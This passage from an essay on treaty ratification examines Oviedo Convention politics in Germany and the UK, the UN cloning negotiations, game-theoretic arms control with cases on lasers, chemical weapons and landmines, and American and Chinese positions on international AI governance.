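Treaties are harder to ratify when legislatures must approve them, especially where approval takes two chambers or a supermajority. Stricter approval rules slowed ratification of the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights and of the women's convention, mainly in countries whose legislatures have real power.

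Federations face another difficulty, because human rights treaties often cover schooling, policing and family law, which states or provinces control. In 1994 the United Nations Human Rights Committee found that a Tasmanian law against sex between men violated the civil and political covenant. Two years later Australia introduced procedures to give its states more say before ratification. In the statistics, federations were slower to ratify the economic and social covenant but quicker to ratify the torture convention, so federalism does not consistently slow ratification.

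Legal tradition was the most consistent obstacle to ratification. Common law countries, where judges make much of the law through precedent, were about 50 to 67 per cent less likely than others to ratify five of the six treaties in any given year. The gap remained after Simmons controlled for British colonial history and parliamentary government. She gives three reasons. A treaty is a code written elsewhere, which fits awkwardly with law that develops case by case. Common law judges also have more freedom to interpret a treaty, so ministers cannot easily foresee what they are accepting. Once judges have built a treaty into their precedents, leaving it may not remove its effects. In 1992, Australia's attorney general, Michael Duffy, explained his country's slow ratification of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights by saying that governments should "assume burdens that are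 known".

### Telling the two views apart

Self-binding adds a second benefit to the cost view's rule for when a state ratifies:

*B* + *p* × *r* × *v* > *p* × *d* × *c*

As before, *B* is benefit, *p* is enforcement, *d* is distance and *c* is cost. The new terms are *r*, the chance that a later government will try to reverse the policy, and *v*, how much today's government wants to prevent that. Stronger enforcement now raises both sides, so it makes joining more attractive when *r* × *v* is larger than *d* × *c* and less attractive when it is smaller.

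Suppose two states both have *B* = 2, *v* = 40 and *d* × *c* = 5, but *r* is 0.3 in the new democracy and 0.02 in the old one. With weak enforcement (*p* = 0.1), both join. With strong enforcement (*p* = 0.8), the new democracy still joins because its benefit of 11.6 exceeds the cost of 4. The old democracy's benefit is only 2.64, so it stays out or asks for an optional clause, as Britain did.

| | Cost view | Self-binding view |
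|---|---|---|
| First to join | States whose law already complies | States whose present policy is at risk from a later government |
| Strong enforcement | Deters states that would have to change | Attracts governments that fear a reversal |
| Timing | After the law has changed | Soon after a political transition, or before an expected loss of power |
| Reservations | On articles that conflict with national law | Few on the policy the government wants to protect |
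| After a change of government | Policy changes as it would have without the treaty | Courts, parliament or campaigners use the treaty to resist a reversal |

Early ratification by a state that already complies is consistent with both views, so it can't show which is right. A better test is a contested policy in a country with strong courts. If the government joins while it still has the votes, accepts the optional enforcement clauses and enters no reservations to the disputed articles, self-binding is the more likely motive. Observers can tell whether the binding worked only when a later government tries to change the law.

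## The view that moral disagreement keeps states out

The third explanation is that governments stay out of a treaty because they object to it on moral grounds. The cost view and the self-binding view both assume that a government accepts the treaty's content, and that it stays out because joining is expensive or joins to protect a policy it likes. Technologies that affect birth, illness and the body readily provoke moral objections. Countries that agree on most human rights still disagree about whether a week-old embryo deserves protection, or whether a doctor may take blood from a patient with dementia for research that will not help that patient. A treaty has to set one rule for all of them, which can be too strict for one state and too lax for another.

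The complaint that the Oviedo Convention is too strict and the complaint that it is too lax have different legal consequences. The convention sets minimum standards, and Article 27 lets any party protect people more than it requires. To join, a state that finds the text too strict must change its law or, where the treaty allows, enter a reservation. A state that finds it too lax can join and keep its stricter law. In the cost view's terms, this state's distance *d* is zero, so it should join. If it stays out anyway, its government or voters may believe that joining would endorse a standard they reject, or would help a later government lower the national standard to the European one. In that case, the benefit *B* is negative, and making the treaty easier to join will not change the state's decision.

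### The provisions that divided governments

Much of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997) restates ordinary medical ethics, such as the rule that patients must consent to treatment. Articles 13, 17, 18 and 21 cover more contested issues.

Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention allows doctors and scientists to modify the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if they do not aim to change the genome of any descendants. It therefore bans heritable genome editing, and a later re-examination left the ban in place, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing*. Because the rule depends on the aim, a cancer treatment that alters a patient's sperm as a side effect would not break it. Supporters of heritable editing consider the article out of date, while some German critics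 thought its wording too loose.

Article 17 covers research on people who cannot consent, such as young children, coma patients and people with advanced dementia. Normally the research must have the potential to bring a real and direct benefit to that person's health. Scientists must also be unable to get comparable results from people who can consent, a legal representative or public body must agree in writing, and the person must not object. As an exception, the second paragraph allows research with no direct benefit to the person, but it must aim to help people of the same age or with the same condition and involve "only minimal risk and minimal burden".

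Article 18 lets each country decide whether to allow research on embryos in the laboratory. If a country allows it, its law must give the embryos "adequate protection", which the article does not define. The second paragraph prohibits creating embryos for research, but a party may let scientists study those left over from fertility treatment.

Article 21 bans financial gain from the human body and its parts "as such". This rules out selling a kidney, though the words "as such" suggest that a clinic may still charge for its work. The ban could divide countries that pay donors from those that do not, but it played little part in the British and German debates.

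Article 26 lets parties restrict some of the convention's provisions, including Article 18 on embryos, for reasons such as public health or the rights of others. Parties cannot restrict Articles 13, 17 and 21 in this way, so the rules on embryos are somewhat more flexible than the rules in those articles.

The United Kingdom and Germany are the two large states that stayed out of the convention. The usual explanation is that the United Kingdom found it too restrictive on embryos and Germany found it too permissive on research without consent. The official records support this explanation much better for Germany than for the United Kingdom.

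### Why Germany did not sign

German objections began while the text was still a draft. In 1996 the Social Democrats and the Greens, then in opposition, put a motion to the Bundestag, the federal parliament. The motion welcomed recent improvements but called the convention unfit for adoption because its protection of human rights still had gaps. Germany abstained when the ministers' deputies of the Council of Europe adopted the text that November.

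In May 1997 the national doctors' congress demanded that Germany ratify the convention only with reservations to six articles, including 13, 17 and 18. The federal government (Bundesregierung) responded in *Bio-Medizin-Konvention und fremdnützige Eingriffe an einwilligungsunfähigen Menschen* (1997), a reply to members of parliament. It explained that Germany could not enter such reservations, because the convention permits them only where national law falls short of a provision. On these articles German law already matched the convention or went further, and Article 27 would let Germany keep that law, so the doctors could get what they wanted without reservations.

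The burden of changing the law therefore does not explain Germany's absence, at least on the disputed points. The dispute was mainly about Article 17, which sets conditions for research on people who cannot consent. Doctors under the Nazi regime had experimented on prisoners and helped to kill disabled people, and many Germans were wary of any such research. In late 1997 more than fifty members of parliament, from both the governing Christian Democrats and the opposition, complained that the article's conditions were very loosely worded.

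The German government defended the article in *Schutz einwilligungsunfähiger Menschen bei Forschungsvorhaben* (1998). Its examples of minimal risk included using samples of blood, urine or saliva that doctors were already taking for a necessary diagnosis, and weighing, measuring or observing a patient. It also pointed to the results of research on children. In the mid-1960s only a small fraction of children with leukaemia survived, but by 1998 treatments developed in Germany cured three-quarters of children with the disease.

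The German government still did not sign the bioethics convention. It wanted the Bundestag to hold a public debate first, and it had not settled its own view on the details of Article 17. *Schlechte Karten für Bioethik-Konvention*, a short report in the German weekly Jungle World, explains that a planned debate was taken off the agenda because the Social Democrats, the Christian Democrats and the liberal FDP were each divided. The medical profession was split too. Shortly before the doctors' congress objected, an ethics commission at the German Medical Association had argued cautiously for allowing the kind of research Article 17 covers, as critics in parliament understood it.

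Disability organisations continued their opposition. A later report in Jungle World partly credits their protests with keeping Germany out, and lists further complaints, including that the convention allows embryo research, which German law prohibited. In 2005 an ethics commission of the Bundestag held a public forum in Tübingen on whether to sign now. Germany's position had not changed when the Bundesregierung (2024) reported to parliament. Disability groups still considered "minimal risk, minimal burden" too vague to protect anyone, parliament had given no clear direction, and the government had not finished forming its opinion, nearly 27 years after the convention opened for signature.

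The German half of the usual account is therefore well documented, except that the government itself never called the convention too permissive. The objections came from disability groups, doctors and members of several parties. *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine*, an overview by the German bioethics reference centre DRZE, reports that the prevailing view among ethicists and lawyers is that the far-reaching criticism is incorrect. But the critics did not have to persuade a majority, because Germany would stay out unless it decided to sign, and that decision would have split the main parties.

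### Why the United Kingdom did not sign

British law does conflict with Article 18. A 1990 Act allows research on embryos up to 14 days after fertilisation and lets a public regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, license scientists to create embryos for it. Baroness Platt told the House of Lords that the authority had allowed the creation of only 118 embryos for research in about a decade (Hansard, 2002). Clinics had 53,497 spare embryos in March 1999, so scientists seldom needed new ones.

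Based on those numbers, the ban in Article 18 would have had little effect on British research in the 1990s, but it would have mattered more later. A Lords committee on which Platt served concluded that some research would probably be necessary on cell nuclear replacement, in which scientists create an embryo by putting the nucleus of a body cell into an egg.

Yet ministers did not give embryos as their reason for staying out. The government told the Lords in April 1999, according to Hansard (1999), that it was consulting on the convention's research provisions as part of a wider review of decision-making for mentally incapacitated people, and that it would be wrong to sign in the meantime. This is the subject of Article 17, the same article that troubled the Germans. The answers then became less specific:

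- In July 2000 a health minister mentioned embryo research, but only as an example of a subject reserved to the London government. Consent to treatment was a devolved matter, as Hansard (2000) records, and ministers were considering how to proceed.
- In May 2002 the government was waiting for the outcome of domestic ethical debates, according to Hansard (2002).
- In March 2004 it still had to settle domestic policy after consultations before it could consider signing, as Hansard (2004) shows.
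- A later answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, pointed to the number of policy areas involved, the mixture of statute and common law, and the powers of the devolved administrations.

The claim that Article 18 kept Britain out is an inference from British law. Ministers may have preferred not to publicise a conflict over embryos, and "complex ethical and legal issues" could easily include it. But there are reasons to doubt that Article 18 was decisive. Britain could have excluded the ban with a reservation, because the 1990 Act was already in force. The stated reasons also resemble the obstacles that Simmons found elsewhere, especially common law and the division of powers within a country. Most likely, Britain stayed out because the convention covered almost all of medicine and raised several unresolved questions at once, including embryo research, and no minister had much to gain by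 settling them.

The convention's breadth also kept Britain out of a ban it supported. In January 1998 the Council of Europe opened an additional protocol against cloning human beings, and 19 states signed it that day. The British government told Parliament that it fully supported the protocol's principle (Hansard, 1999). But only states that had signed the main convention could sign the protocol, and Britain was still consulting on provisions "entirely unrelated to cloning". Germany also opposed cloning people, but it faced the same barrier because of disagreements over other areas of medicine that the convention covered.

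### The United Nations cloning negotiations, 2001 to 2005

Cloning also produced the clearest case of moral disagreement defeating a treaty. Scientists can use an embryo made by cell nuclear replacement for two purposes. In reproductive cloning, they would place it in a womb so that a child is born with the same nuclear genes as an existing or dead person. In research cloning, usually called therapeutic cloning, they take stem cells from the embryo after four or five days, which destroys it. Almost every government wanted to ban reproductive cloning, but they disagreed about whether to ban research cloning too.

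France and Germany started the UN negotiations on a cloning treaty, according to the *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003) by the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group. In December 2001 the General Assembly set up a committee to consider a convention against reproductive cloning only. The chronology in the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* records that the committee met in February 2002 and a working group met that September, but by November the Assembly's legal committee had two competing proposals and put the matter off for a year.

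By autumn 2003, Costa Rica and 44 other states, including the United States, Italy, Spain and Portugal, were sponsoring a proposal to negotiate a ban on all human cloning. Belgium and 13 others, including the United Kingdom, China, Japan and Brazil, were sponsoring a proposal for a ban on reproductive cloning. The Belgian proposal left each state to control other cloning "by adopting a ban or imposing a moratorium or regulating" it (UN News, 2003). Both proposals were instructions to negotiators, so after two years the states had still not agreed on what to negotiate.

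On 6 November 2003 Iran, on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the debate for two years. The legal committee agreed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. All 14 sponsors of the Belgian draft voted to postpone, although this also delayed the ban they wanted. None of the 45 sponsors of the Costa Rican draft did. The Belgian draft's sponsors evidently preferred having no treaty for the time being to risking a mandate for a total ban.

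Costa Rica then tried to reverse the result in the full General Assembly. According to Aschwanden, in *UN to vote on cloning in one year, not two*, its supporters apparently found that they lacked the votes for their own proposal and settled for a shorter delay. On 9 December the Assembly put the subject back on its agenda for 2004. The British representative said his country would never join a convention aimed at a global ban on therapeutic cloning, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Decides to Include Item on Reproductive Cloning in Its Agenda*. In October 2004 Costa Rica's foreign minister, Roberto Tovar, told the legal committee that his country could not accept creating human embryos in order to destroy them (United Nations, 2004).

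In November 2004 the committee avoided another divisive vote by dropping the treaty in favor of a nonbinding declaration. A working group finished the text in February 2005, and on 8 March the General Assembly adopted it by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Another 36 of the 191 members were absent, so fewer than half of all members voted for it. The declaration asks states to ban every kind of human cloning, inasmuch as it is "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life".

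States did not agree even on this wording. South Africa's representative thought it was deliberately ambiguous so that countries could continue research, and abstained. The British representative voted against it because "human life" might include embryos. According to the United Nations (2005), he blamed the loss of a binding ban on the "intransigence" of states that would not let others permit research. Singapore's delegate said the original initiative had been "hijacked", while Costa Rica's blamed a small group that rejected any mention of human life. China, India, Japan and South Korea voted no, and several opponents said the declaration would not change their policies.

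Some states' votes depended on more than their views on cloning. Norway banned both kinds of cloning at home but voted against the declaration because it lacked consensus. Switzerland and Liechtenstein had sponsored the Belgian draft but still voted for the declaration.

### How widening a ban can cost the whole treaty

Nearly universal support for banning one practice was not enough, because governments were choosing between whole treaties. Their actions suggest the following preferences, though the ranking for Costa Rica's side is partly a guess.

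| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica's side | Ban on all cloning | No treaty for now | Ban on reproductive cloning only |
| Belgium's side | Ban on reproductive cloning only | No treaty for now | Ban on all cloning |

With these preferences, each treaty is worse than no treaty for at least one side, even though both sides want to ban reproductive cloning. If either side ranked "no treaty" last, there would be a treaty both could accept.

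People who wanted to ban all cloning had two reasons to refuse a treaty that banned only reproductive cloning. Such a treaty would allow scientists to make cloned embryos but forbid them to implant any, which those who regard embryos as human beings could see as an instruction to destroy them. The ban on reproductive cloning was also popular, and withholding support for a separate ban was their best means of pressing other states to accept the unpopular ban on making cloned embryos for research. They would have lost that leverage once a narrow treaty was in place.

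A bare majority could perhaps have forced through a mandate for a total ban, but a vote cannot make a state ratify. The United Kingdom, China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore all wanted to keep research cloning available and would probably have stayed out. The treaty would then have had many parties with little cloning research to give up.

The Council of Europe's cloning protocol avoided the same dispute by leaving "human being" undefined. It prohibits creating "a human being genetically identical to another human being" but defines only "genetically identical", so each state can decide whether an embryo counts. The German government described the draft in 1997 as a general ban on cloning people, whatever the method or purpose, while the British government supported the finished protocol as a measure against reproductive cloning. Similarly vague wording failed at the United Nations in 2005,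 perhaps because after three years of argument each side expected the other to exploit it.

### Moral reasons and commercial interests

A sceptic can accept these facts and still doubt the motives, because governments seldom admit that they reject a treaty to protect an industry, and a moral reason sounds better. Britain had a great deal to protect. On 7 March 2005, the day before the General Assembly's vote, ministers announced that funding for biotechnology, including stem cells, would rise to more than £1 billion over three years, according to the UK Government's *Government Response to the Report from the House of Commons*. Concern about competition has lasted. *We're reviewing the 14-day limit on human embryo research*, a later article in The House, linked that review to fears that Britain would lose its lead.

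The same suspicion applies to the supporters of a total ban. According to CBS News, they were mainly developing countries, and a state without stem cell laboratories can oppose research on embryos without giving up any research of its own.

The funding fits both explanations, because a government that considers embryo research ethical will naturally pay for it. Strict national rules also prove little. Scientists told the Lords committee that clear, effective regulation attracts good researchers, so Britain's 14-day limit could serve both moral and commercial aims.

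Cases in which values and interests conflict provide better evidence. The United States had a large biotechnology industry, yet it backed a ban that would have been stricter than its own domestic law, as The Washington Times (2003) reported. Commercial interest would have been a reason to oppose the ban. Germany's refusal to sign is weaker evidence than it seems, because national law stayed the same either way and the refusal did not restrict any researcher. It shows that the objections were politically strong, but not that anyone gave anything up for them.

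Changes of position can also help distinguish party beliefs from economic interests. A change that follows an election probably reflects beliefs, while one that follows the market, such as a softening after scientists find a cheaper substitute for the banned technique, probably reflects interests. In 2003 Spain sponsored the proposal to ban all cloning and spoke against postponing the debate. By March 2005 it supported therapeutic cloning and voted against the declaration. Its research industry can hardly have been transformed in those sixteen months, but a Socialist government had replaced a conservative one in 2004.

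Internal papers would also help, especially records of whom a ministry consulted and whether it estimated the cost to companies. So would a government's response to an offer of concessions. A government protecting an industry may accept a transition period, a share in the technology or money for alternative research. The same offer would probably not persuade a government that believes the practice is wrong, or that it has a duty to let patients benefit from it.

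## The view that states refuse limits on technologies that give them an advantage

The fourth explanation is that a state may refuse to join a treaty because it fears a rival will stay out, even if it agrees with all the terms and could carry them out cheaply. If a technology brings military power or wealth, a state that gives it up while its rival keeps it may end up worse off than if there were no treaty. Its decision therefore depends more on who else joins and whether they keep their word than on its own laws or morals.

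Agreed limits on weapons are rare. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) treats this as a puzzle, because rivals could negotiate the same settlement without paying for the arms. States spent about 2.2 per cent of world output on their militaries in 2016. Sceptics expect such limits to be rare. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, rejects the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities "they deem critical to their political goals". It adds that, to protect negotiations, the United States tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

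### A game with two states

Suppose two rivals, A and B, are each deciding whether to build a new weapon. Building it costs 2. If only one builds it, that state gains an advantage worth 6 and the other loses 6. If both build it, the advantages cancel out and each state is left with a loss of 2. These numbers are invented. The first number in each cell is A's result.

| | B goes without | B builds |
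|---|---|---|
| A goes without | 0, 0 | −6, 4 |
| A builds | 4, −6 | −2, −2 |

State A does better by building, whatever state B does. If B does not build, A gets 4 instead of 0, and if B builds, A gets −2 instead of −6. The same is true for B, so both build and get −2, although both would prefer 0. A promise alone does not help, because each would gain by breaking it. The tariff model of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom has the same structure, but a state that loses from a broken tariff deal can raise its own tariffs later, while a weapon may decide a war before the other side catches up.

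**Detection** can change the outcome. Suppose B has a chance *q* of noticing A's cheating early enough to build the weapon too. A's expected result from cheating is then

4 × (1 − *q*) + (−2) × *q* = 4 − 6*q*

Keeping the treaty gives A a payoff of 0, so A gains by cheating only if *q*, the chance of detection, is below two-thirds. The payoff from cheating is 1 at *q* = 0.5 and −1.4 at *q* = 0.9. Even with good detection, each state will give up the technology only if it expects the other to do the same, and a treaty can create that expectation.

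The difficulty is that detection may itself be dangerous. A state can prove its compliance by letting its rival look around, but inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. If this exposure costs each state 3, an inspected treaty leaves both at −3, which is worse than the arms race. Coe and Vaynman consider this trade-off the main obstacle to arms control, and they find it in three periods:

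- After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.
- Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany stayed weaker. The most successful agreement covered only large warships, which spies could monitor.
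- During the Cold War, most agreements covered only arms that each superpower could monitor by itself.

The weapon's usefulness matters even more. If its advantage is worth 1 instead of 6 and it still costs 2 to build, a state that builds it alone gets −1. Each state then does better without it, whatever the other does. A treaty could gain parties quickly but change very little, because neither state would have gained by building the weapon anyway.

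A lead can make a state refuse even a treaty that nobody could break. In the original weapon example, if A is so far ahead that it keeps an advantage worth 3 when both build, A gets 1 from the race and B gets −5. B would welcome a treaty that put both at 0, but A would not. B could offer A something in return, such as a trade concession, and anything worth between 1 and 5 would leave both better off. In practice, A would have to trust B to keep providing it after A had given up its lead.

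### Blinding lasers

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviews attempts to limit weapons since ancient times. It concludes that a weapon's military value matters most, and that governments weigh this value against how horrible the weapon seems. A ban also works better if its terms are simple and states can see whether others are complying.

Lasers that permanently blind soldiers seemed horrible and turned out to have little military value. By 1995, several armies had worked on laser weapons for at least twenty years, but Human Rights Watch believed none had fielded them in significant numbers. The United States was a leading opponent of a ban until that summer. On 31 August it approved a contract for fifty prototypes of a rifle-mounted laser that the Army said could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet. The next day, Defense Secretary William Perry declared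 blinding unacceptable as a method of warfare.

About a month later the Pentagon cancelled the weapon. Civilian leaders there had concluded that the laser was "of little real value", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*, and its backpack was so heavy that a soldier could have carried nothing else. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) reported that the United States then joined 43 other countries in approving a ban in Vienna.

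The ban, a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, entered into force on 30 July 1998. China joined that year, Russia in 1999 and the United States in 2009, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* shows 111 parties to the protocol as of March 2025.

The weapon's low usefulness explains this result better than verification, which cannot explain it because the protocol has no inspectors. The protocol's narrow wording also helped, since it still lets armies dazzle an enemy temporarily. But the Pentagon was ready to buy prototypes until the day before Perry's statement, and it called the weapon nearly worthless only after human rights groups had protested. The protests probably mattered, though they would have been less likely to succeed against a weapon that armies already relied on.

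### Chemical weapons

Poison gas is more useful than a blinding laser. Scharre and Lamberth point out that even the threat of gas forces soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and aim. Yet nearly every state has accepted a complete ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force on 29 April 1997 and has 193 parties, including the United States, Russia and China, according to the Arms Control Association. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the convention, lists only four states outside it: Egypt, North Korea, South Sudan and Israel, which signed but never ratified it (OPCW 2025).

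The convention provides for inspections of chemical plants and for challenge inspections, which one party can request at a site in another. Inspections fit the game well, since the weapon has some value and a state could hide a stockpile. But armies mostly refrained from using gas before there were any inspectors. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned its use without providing for verification, and Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that they would no longer be bound if an enemy broke it. Germany killed with gas on a large scale in the Second World War, but never used it against powers that could retaliate with gas. Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria later used it against its own people, who could not retaliate.

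Fear of reprisal can deter states from *using* gas, because the victims notice an attack. A ban on *making and keeping* it needs inspections, so verification best explains how the Chemical Weapons Convention could go further than the 1925 Geneva Protocol. Even with verification, states are less willing to give up more useful weapons. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than gas, but they give their owners a decisive advantage, and no treaty has led all of those owners to disarm.

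Security threats may explain why some of these states have not joined. Egypt and Israel have fought several wars with each other, and North Korea has no peace treaty with South Korea. South Sudan, which became independent only in 2011, is more likely to have had other priorities.

### The withdrawals from the landmine ban

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person sets them off. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the convention entered into force in 1999 and had 166 parties before the recent withdrawals. Russia and the United States never joined. The United States argued that it still needed mines on the Korean peninsula.

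*Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* (Liang, 2025) reports that on 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland said they would recommend leaving the treaty. They cited growing threats to NATO members that border Russia and Belarus. Finland's prime minister made a similar announcement in April, and all five countries gave six months' notice that summer. The Baltic states left on 27 December 2025 and Finland on 10 January 2026. Poland's withdrawal was due on 20 February, according to MAG, a mine-clearance charity.

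Estonia (2025) told the other parties that it had reassessed its security needs because of the "drastically deteriorated security environment" in its region. Finland's defence minister, Antti Häkkänen, said intelligence about Russia's mass use of infantry in Ukraine had made anti-personnel mines worth examining, according to South Asia Times' *Poland and Baltic States to Dump Landmines Treaty Citing Russian Threat*.

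Russia had never promised to give up mines, so these decisions were not a response to cheating. The best explanation is that the threat from Russia made mines more useful. All five states had gone without mines while a neighbour kept them, which is the worst outcome for a player in the game. This did them little harm while an attack seemed unlikely, but the possible loss looked much larger after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

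The strategic view explains less well why these states joined even though Russia had not. It also does not explain why Norway, another NATO member bordering Russia, did not leave with them. Governments facing a similar threat evidently weighed the harm that mines do to civilians differently, or had other means of defence.

Ukraine could not withdraw from the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, because it was already at war and the convention does not let a state withdraw during an armed conflict. In July 2025, Ukraine announced that it was suspending the convention instead. The other parties rejected this because the text does not allow suspension either.

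### The American and Chinese positions on AI

The United States has repeatedly rejected international control of AI since 2025. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said at a UN debate that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). The United States also told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that such efforts were "counterproductive" and that AI governance must respect national sovereignty.

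Kratsios (2026) gave the fullest explanation in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He argued that rules should be local because people's needs differ, and that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He said safety could also become an excuse for centralised power, which would make tyrannical use of AI more likely. He described international efforts as either "purely symbolic" or a sacrifice of self-determination, and called the administration's AI plan a strategy for winning "the AI race".

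In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and that he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He repeated the point to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. He has also warned that international control of AI could hold the United States back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

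This only partly resembles the leader in the game, which prefers a race to a treaty. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against a UN scientific panel on AI, AP (2026) reported, although the panel would not limit any country's capabilities. The American position also changed with the government. In 2024 the United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI, and in 2025 it voted against a similar one, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States already had its lead in 2024, and a general dislike of international bodies explains the change at least as well as strategic advantage does.

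China is more open in public to international governance of AI. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said in 2024 that the UN should be central to AI governance, and he objected to American limits on investment in Chinese AI, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. In September 2026, The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* described China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Xi Jinping called at the Shenzhen meeting for AI to remain under human control and for cooperation on safety.

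None of these statements commits China to a particular limit on its own models or weapons. In the game, the state that is behind gains most from a treaty, so it would support one out of self-interest. A government worried about losing control of AI would make similar statements. Only China's response to a draft that placed heavy obligations on it would show which motive is stronger.

Russia's conduct fits the strategic view more closely. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that Russia opposed the 2025 resolution on military AI but introduced one on AI governance a year later. That draft covered only non-military uses. The United States and the European Union objected, but a UN committee approved it on 25 November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The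 EU had ratified the Council of Europe's AI Convention six months earlier, so objecting to a UN text does not always mean hostility to binding rules.

When leading states resist limits, countries with less advanced AI may respond by building their own. In June 2026 Lord Brooke told the House of Lords that any international agreement depended on China and the United States, and that the United States preferred to lead. The minister replied by describing Britain's sovereign AI fund and its plans for more computing power (Hansard, 2026).

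### When rivals have accepted limits

The Cold War is the main evidence against the strategic view. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their ballistic missile defences in 1972, and in 1987 they agreed to eliminate their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. According to Scharre and Lamberth, both also held back from anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs without a formal agreement. They were rivals, but both feared that some weapons could turn a crisis into a nuclear war. Agreement was also easier because only two states had to consent.

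Shared fear of the technology itself can make rival states willing to negotiate a treaty. Suppose each state that builds the weapon adds 2 to a danger that both face, such as an accident. The leader, which got 1 from the race, now gets −3 and prefers a treaty. But it would get 2 by cheating alone, so the treaty still needs verification.

Verification has a better record than sceptics suggest. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) examined three types of nuclear treaty and found no known major failure in the strongest widely used verification system for each, though weaker earlier systems had failed. It expresses "qualified optimism" about checking AI development that needs very large amounts of computing power. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), however, expects military AI to present more obstacles than biological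 weapons, because software is intangible, changes quickly and is hard to classify as civilian or military.

Agreements between rivals can also be temporary. The United States withdrew from the missile defence treaty in 2002 and from the intermediate-range treaty in 2019. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that domestic political changes, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. If so, a rival's refusal today does not reliably predict what it will accept in ten years.

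To accept limits on AI, the governments involved would have to fear the technology as well as each other. In Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Xinhua reported that several leaders of American AI companies had recently asked for a coordinated slowdown because they saw a possibility of losing control. The prospects for proposed limits on frontier AI, and for the long-running talks on autonomous weapons, depend partly on whether governments come to share that concern.

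### Why biomedicine is different

Banning embryo research does not make a country easier to invade, even if its neighbour allows it. In the game, the loss from being the only country to give up the technology falls from 6 to almost nothing, so each government can follow its own moral views whatever the others do. Military rivalry should therefore have little influence on which countries join the Oviedo Convention.

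Countries still compete for scientists, companies and patients. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, note that states want to curb costly military competition without limiting valuable civilian uses of the same technology. Almost all of biomedicine's value is civilian. Suppose a country that permits a practice gains an industry worth 1 from a stricter neighbour. A government whose moral objection to the practice is worth 3 will ban it anyway, while one whose objection is worth 0.5 will permit it whatever its neighbour does, although it would prefer that both countries ban it.

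A treaty could be useful to two such governments. Each could easily see if the other cheated by changing its law, because laws are public, but a quiet failure to enforce the ban would be harder to detect. The stakes would also rise if governments came to believe that heritable genome editing could give their population a lasting economic or military advantage. For now, if competition affects the Oviedo Convention at all, countries with large biotechnology industries should be the ones that stay out or use reservations to exclude the rules on embryos.

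## Which states joined the Oviedo Convention, and when

The Oviedo Convention is a useful test of the four explanations because every member of the Council of Europe has been free to join it and the dates they joined are public. By 14 November 2025, 31 of the 46 members had ratified it, according to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025). Six had signed without ratifying: Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden and Ukraine. The other nine had never signed: Austria, Azerbaijan, Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Liechtenstein, Malta, Monaco and the United Kingdom.

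The Oviedo Convention probably still has 31 parties. The Dutch Treaty Database listed 31 in July 2026, and the Council of Europe's monthly lists, *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), show no new signatures or ratifications from September to November.

Two-thirds of the membership is a respectable result for a treaty of this kind. In *The specificity and added value of the acquis*, McBride (2009) reviewed the Council of Europe's treaties for its Parliamentary Assembly and found that many actually affected only half the members or fewer. But of the ten countries that founded the Council in 1949, only Denmark, France and Norway have ratified the convention. France is the only G7 country to have done so. Germany, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Sweden, which all do a great deal of biomedical research, have not ratified.

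### The timeline

Twenty-one states signed the Oviedo Convention when it opened on 4 April 1997. It needed five ratifications to enter into force, four of them from members of the Council of Europe. Slovakia ratified first, in January 1998, and San Marino, Greece and Slovenia followed that year. Denmark became the fifth on 10 August 1999, and the convention entered into force on 1 December.

| Period | States that ratified, in order | Total |
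|---|---|---|
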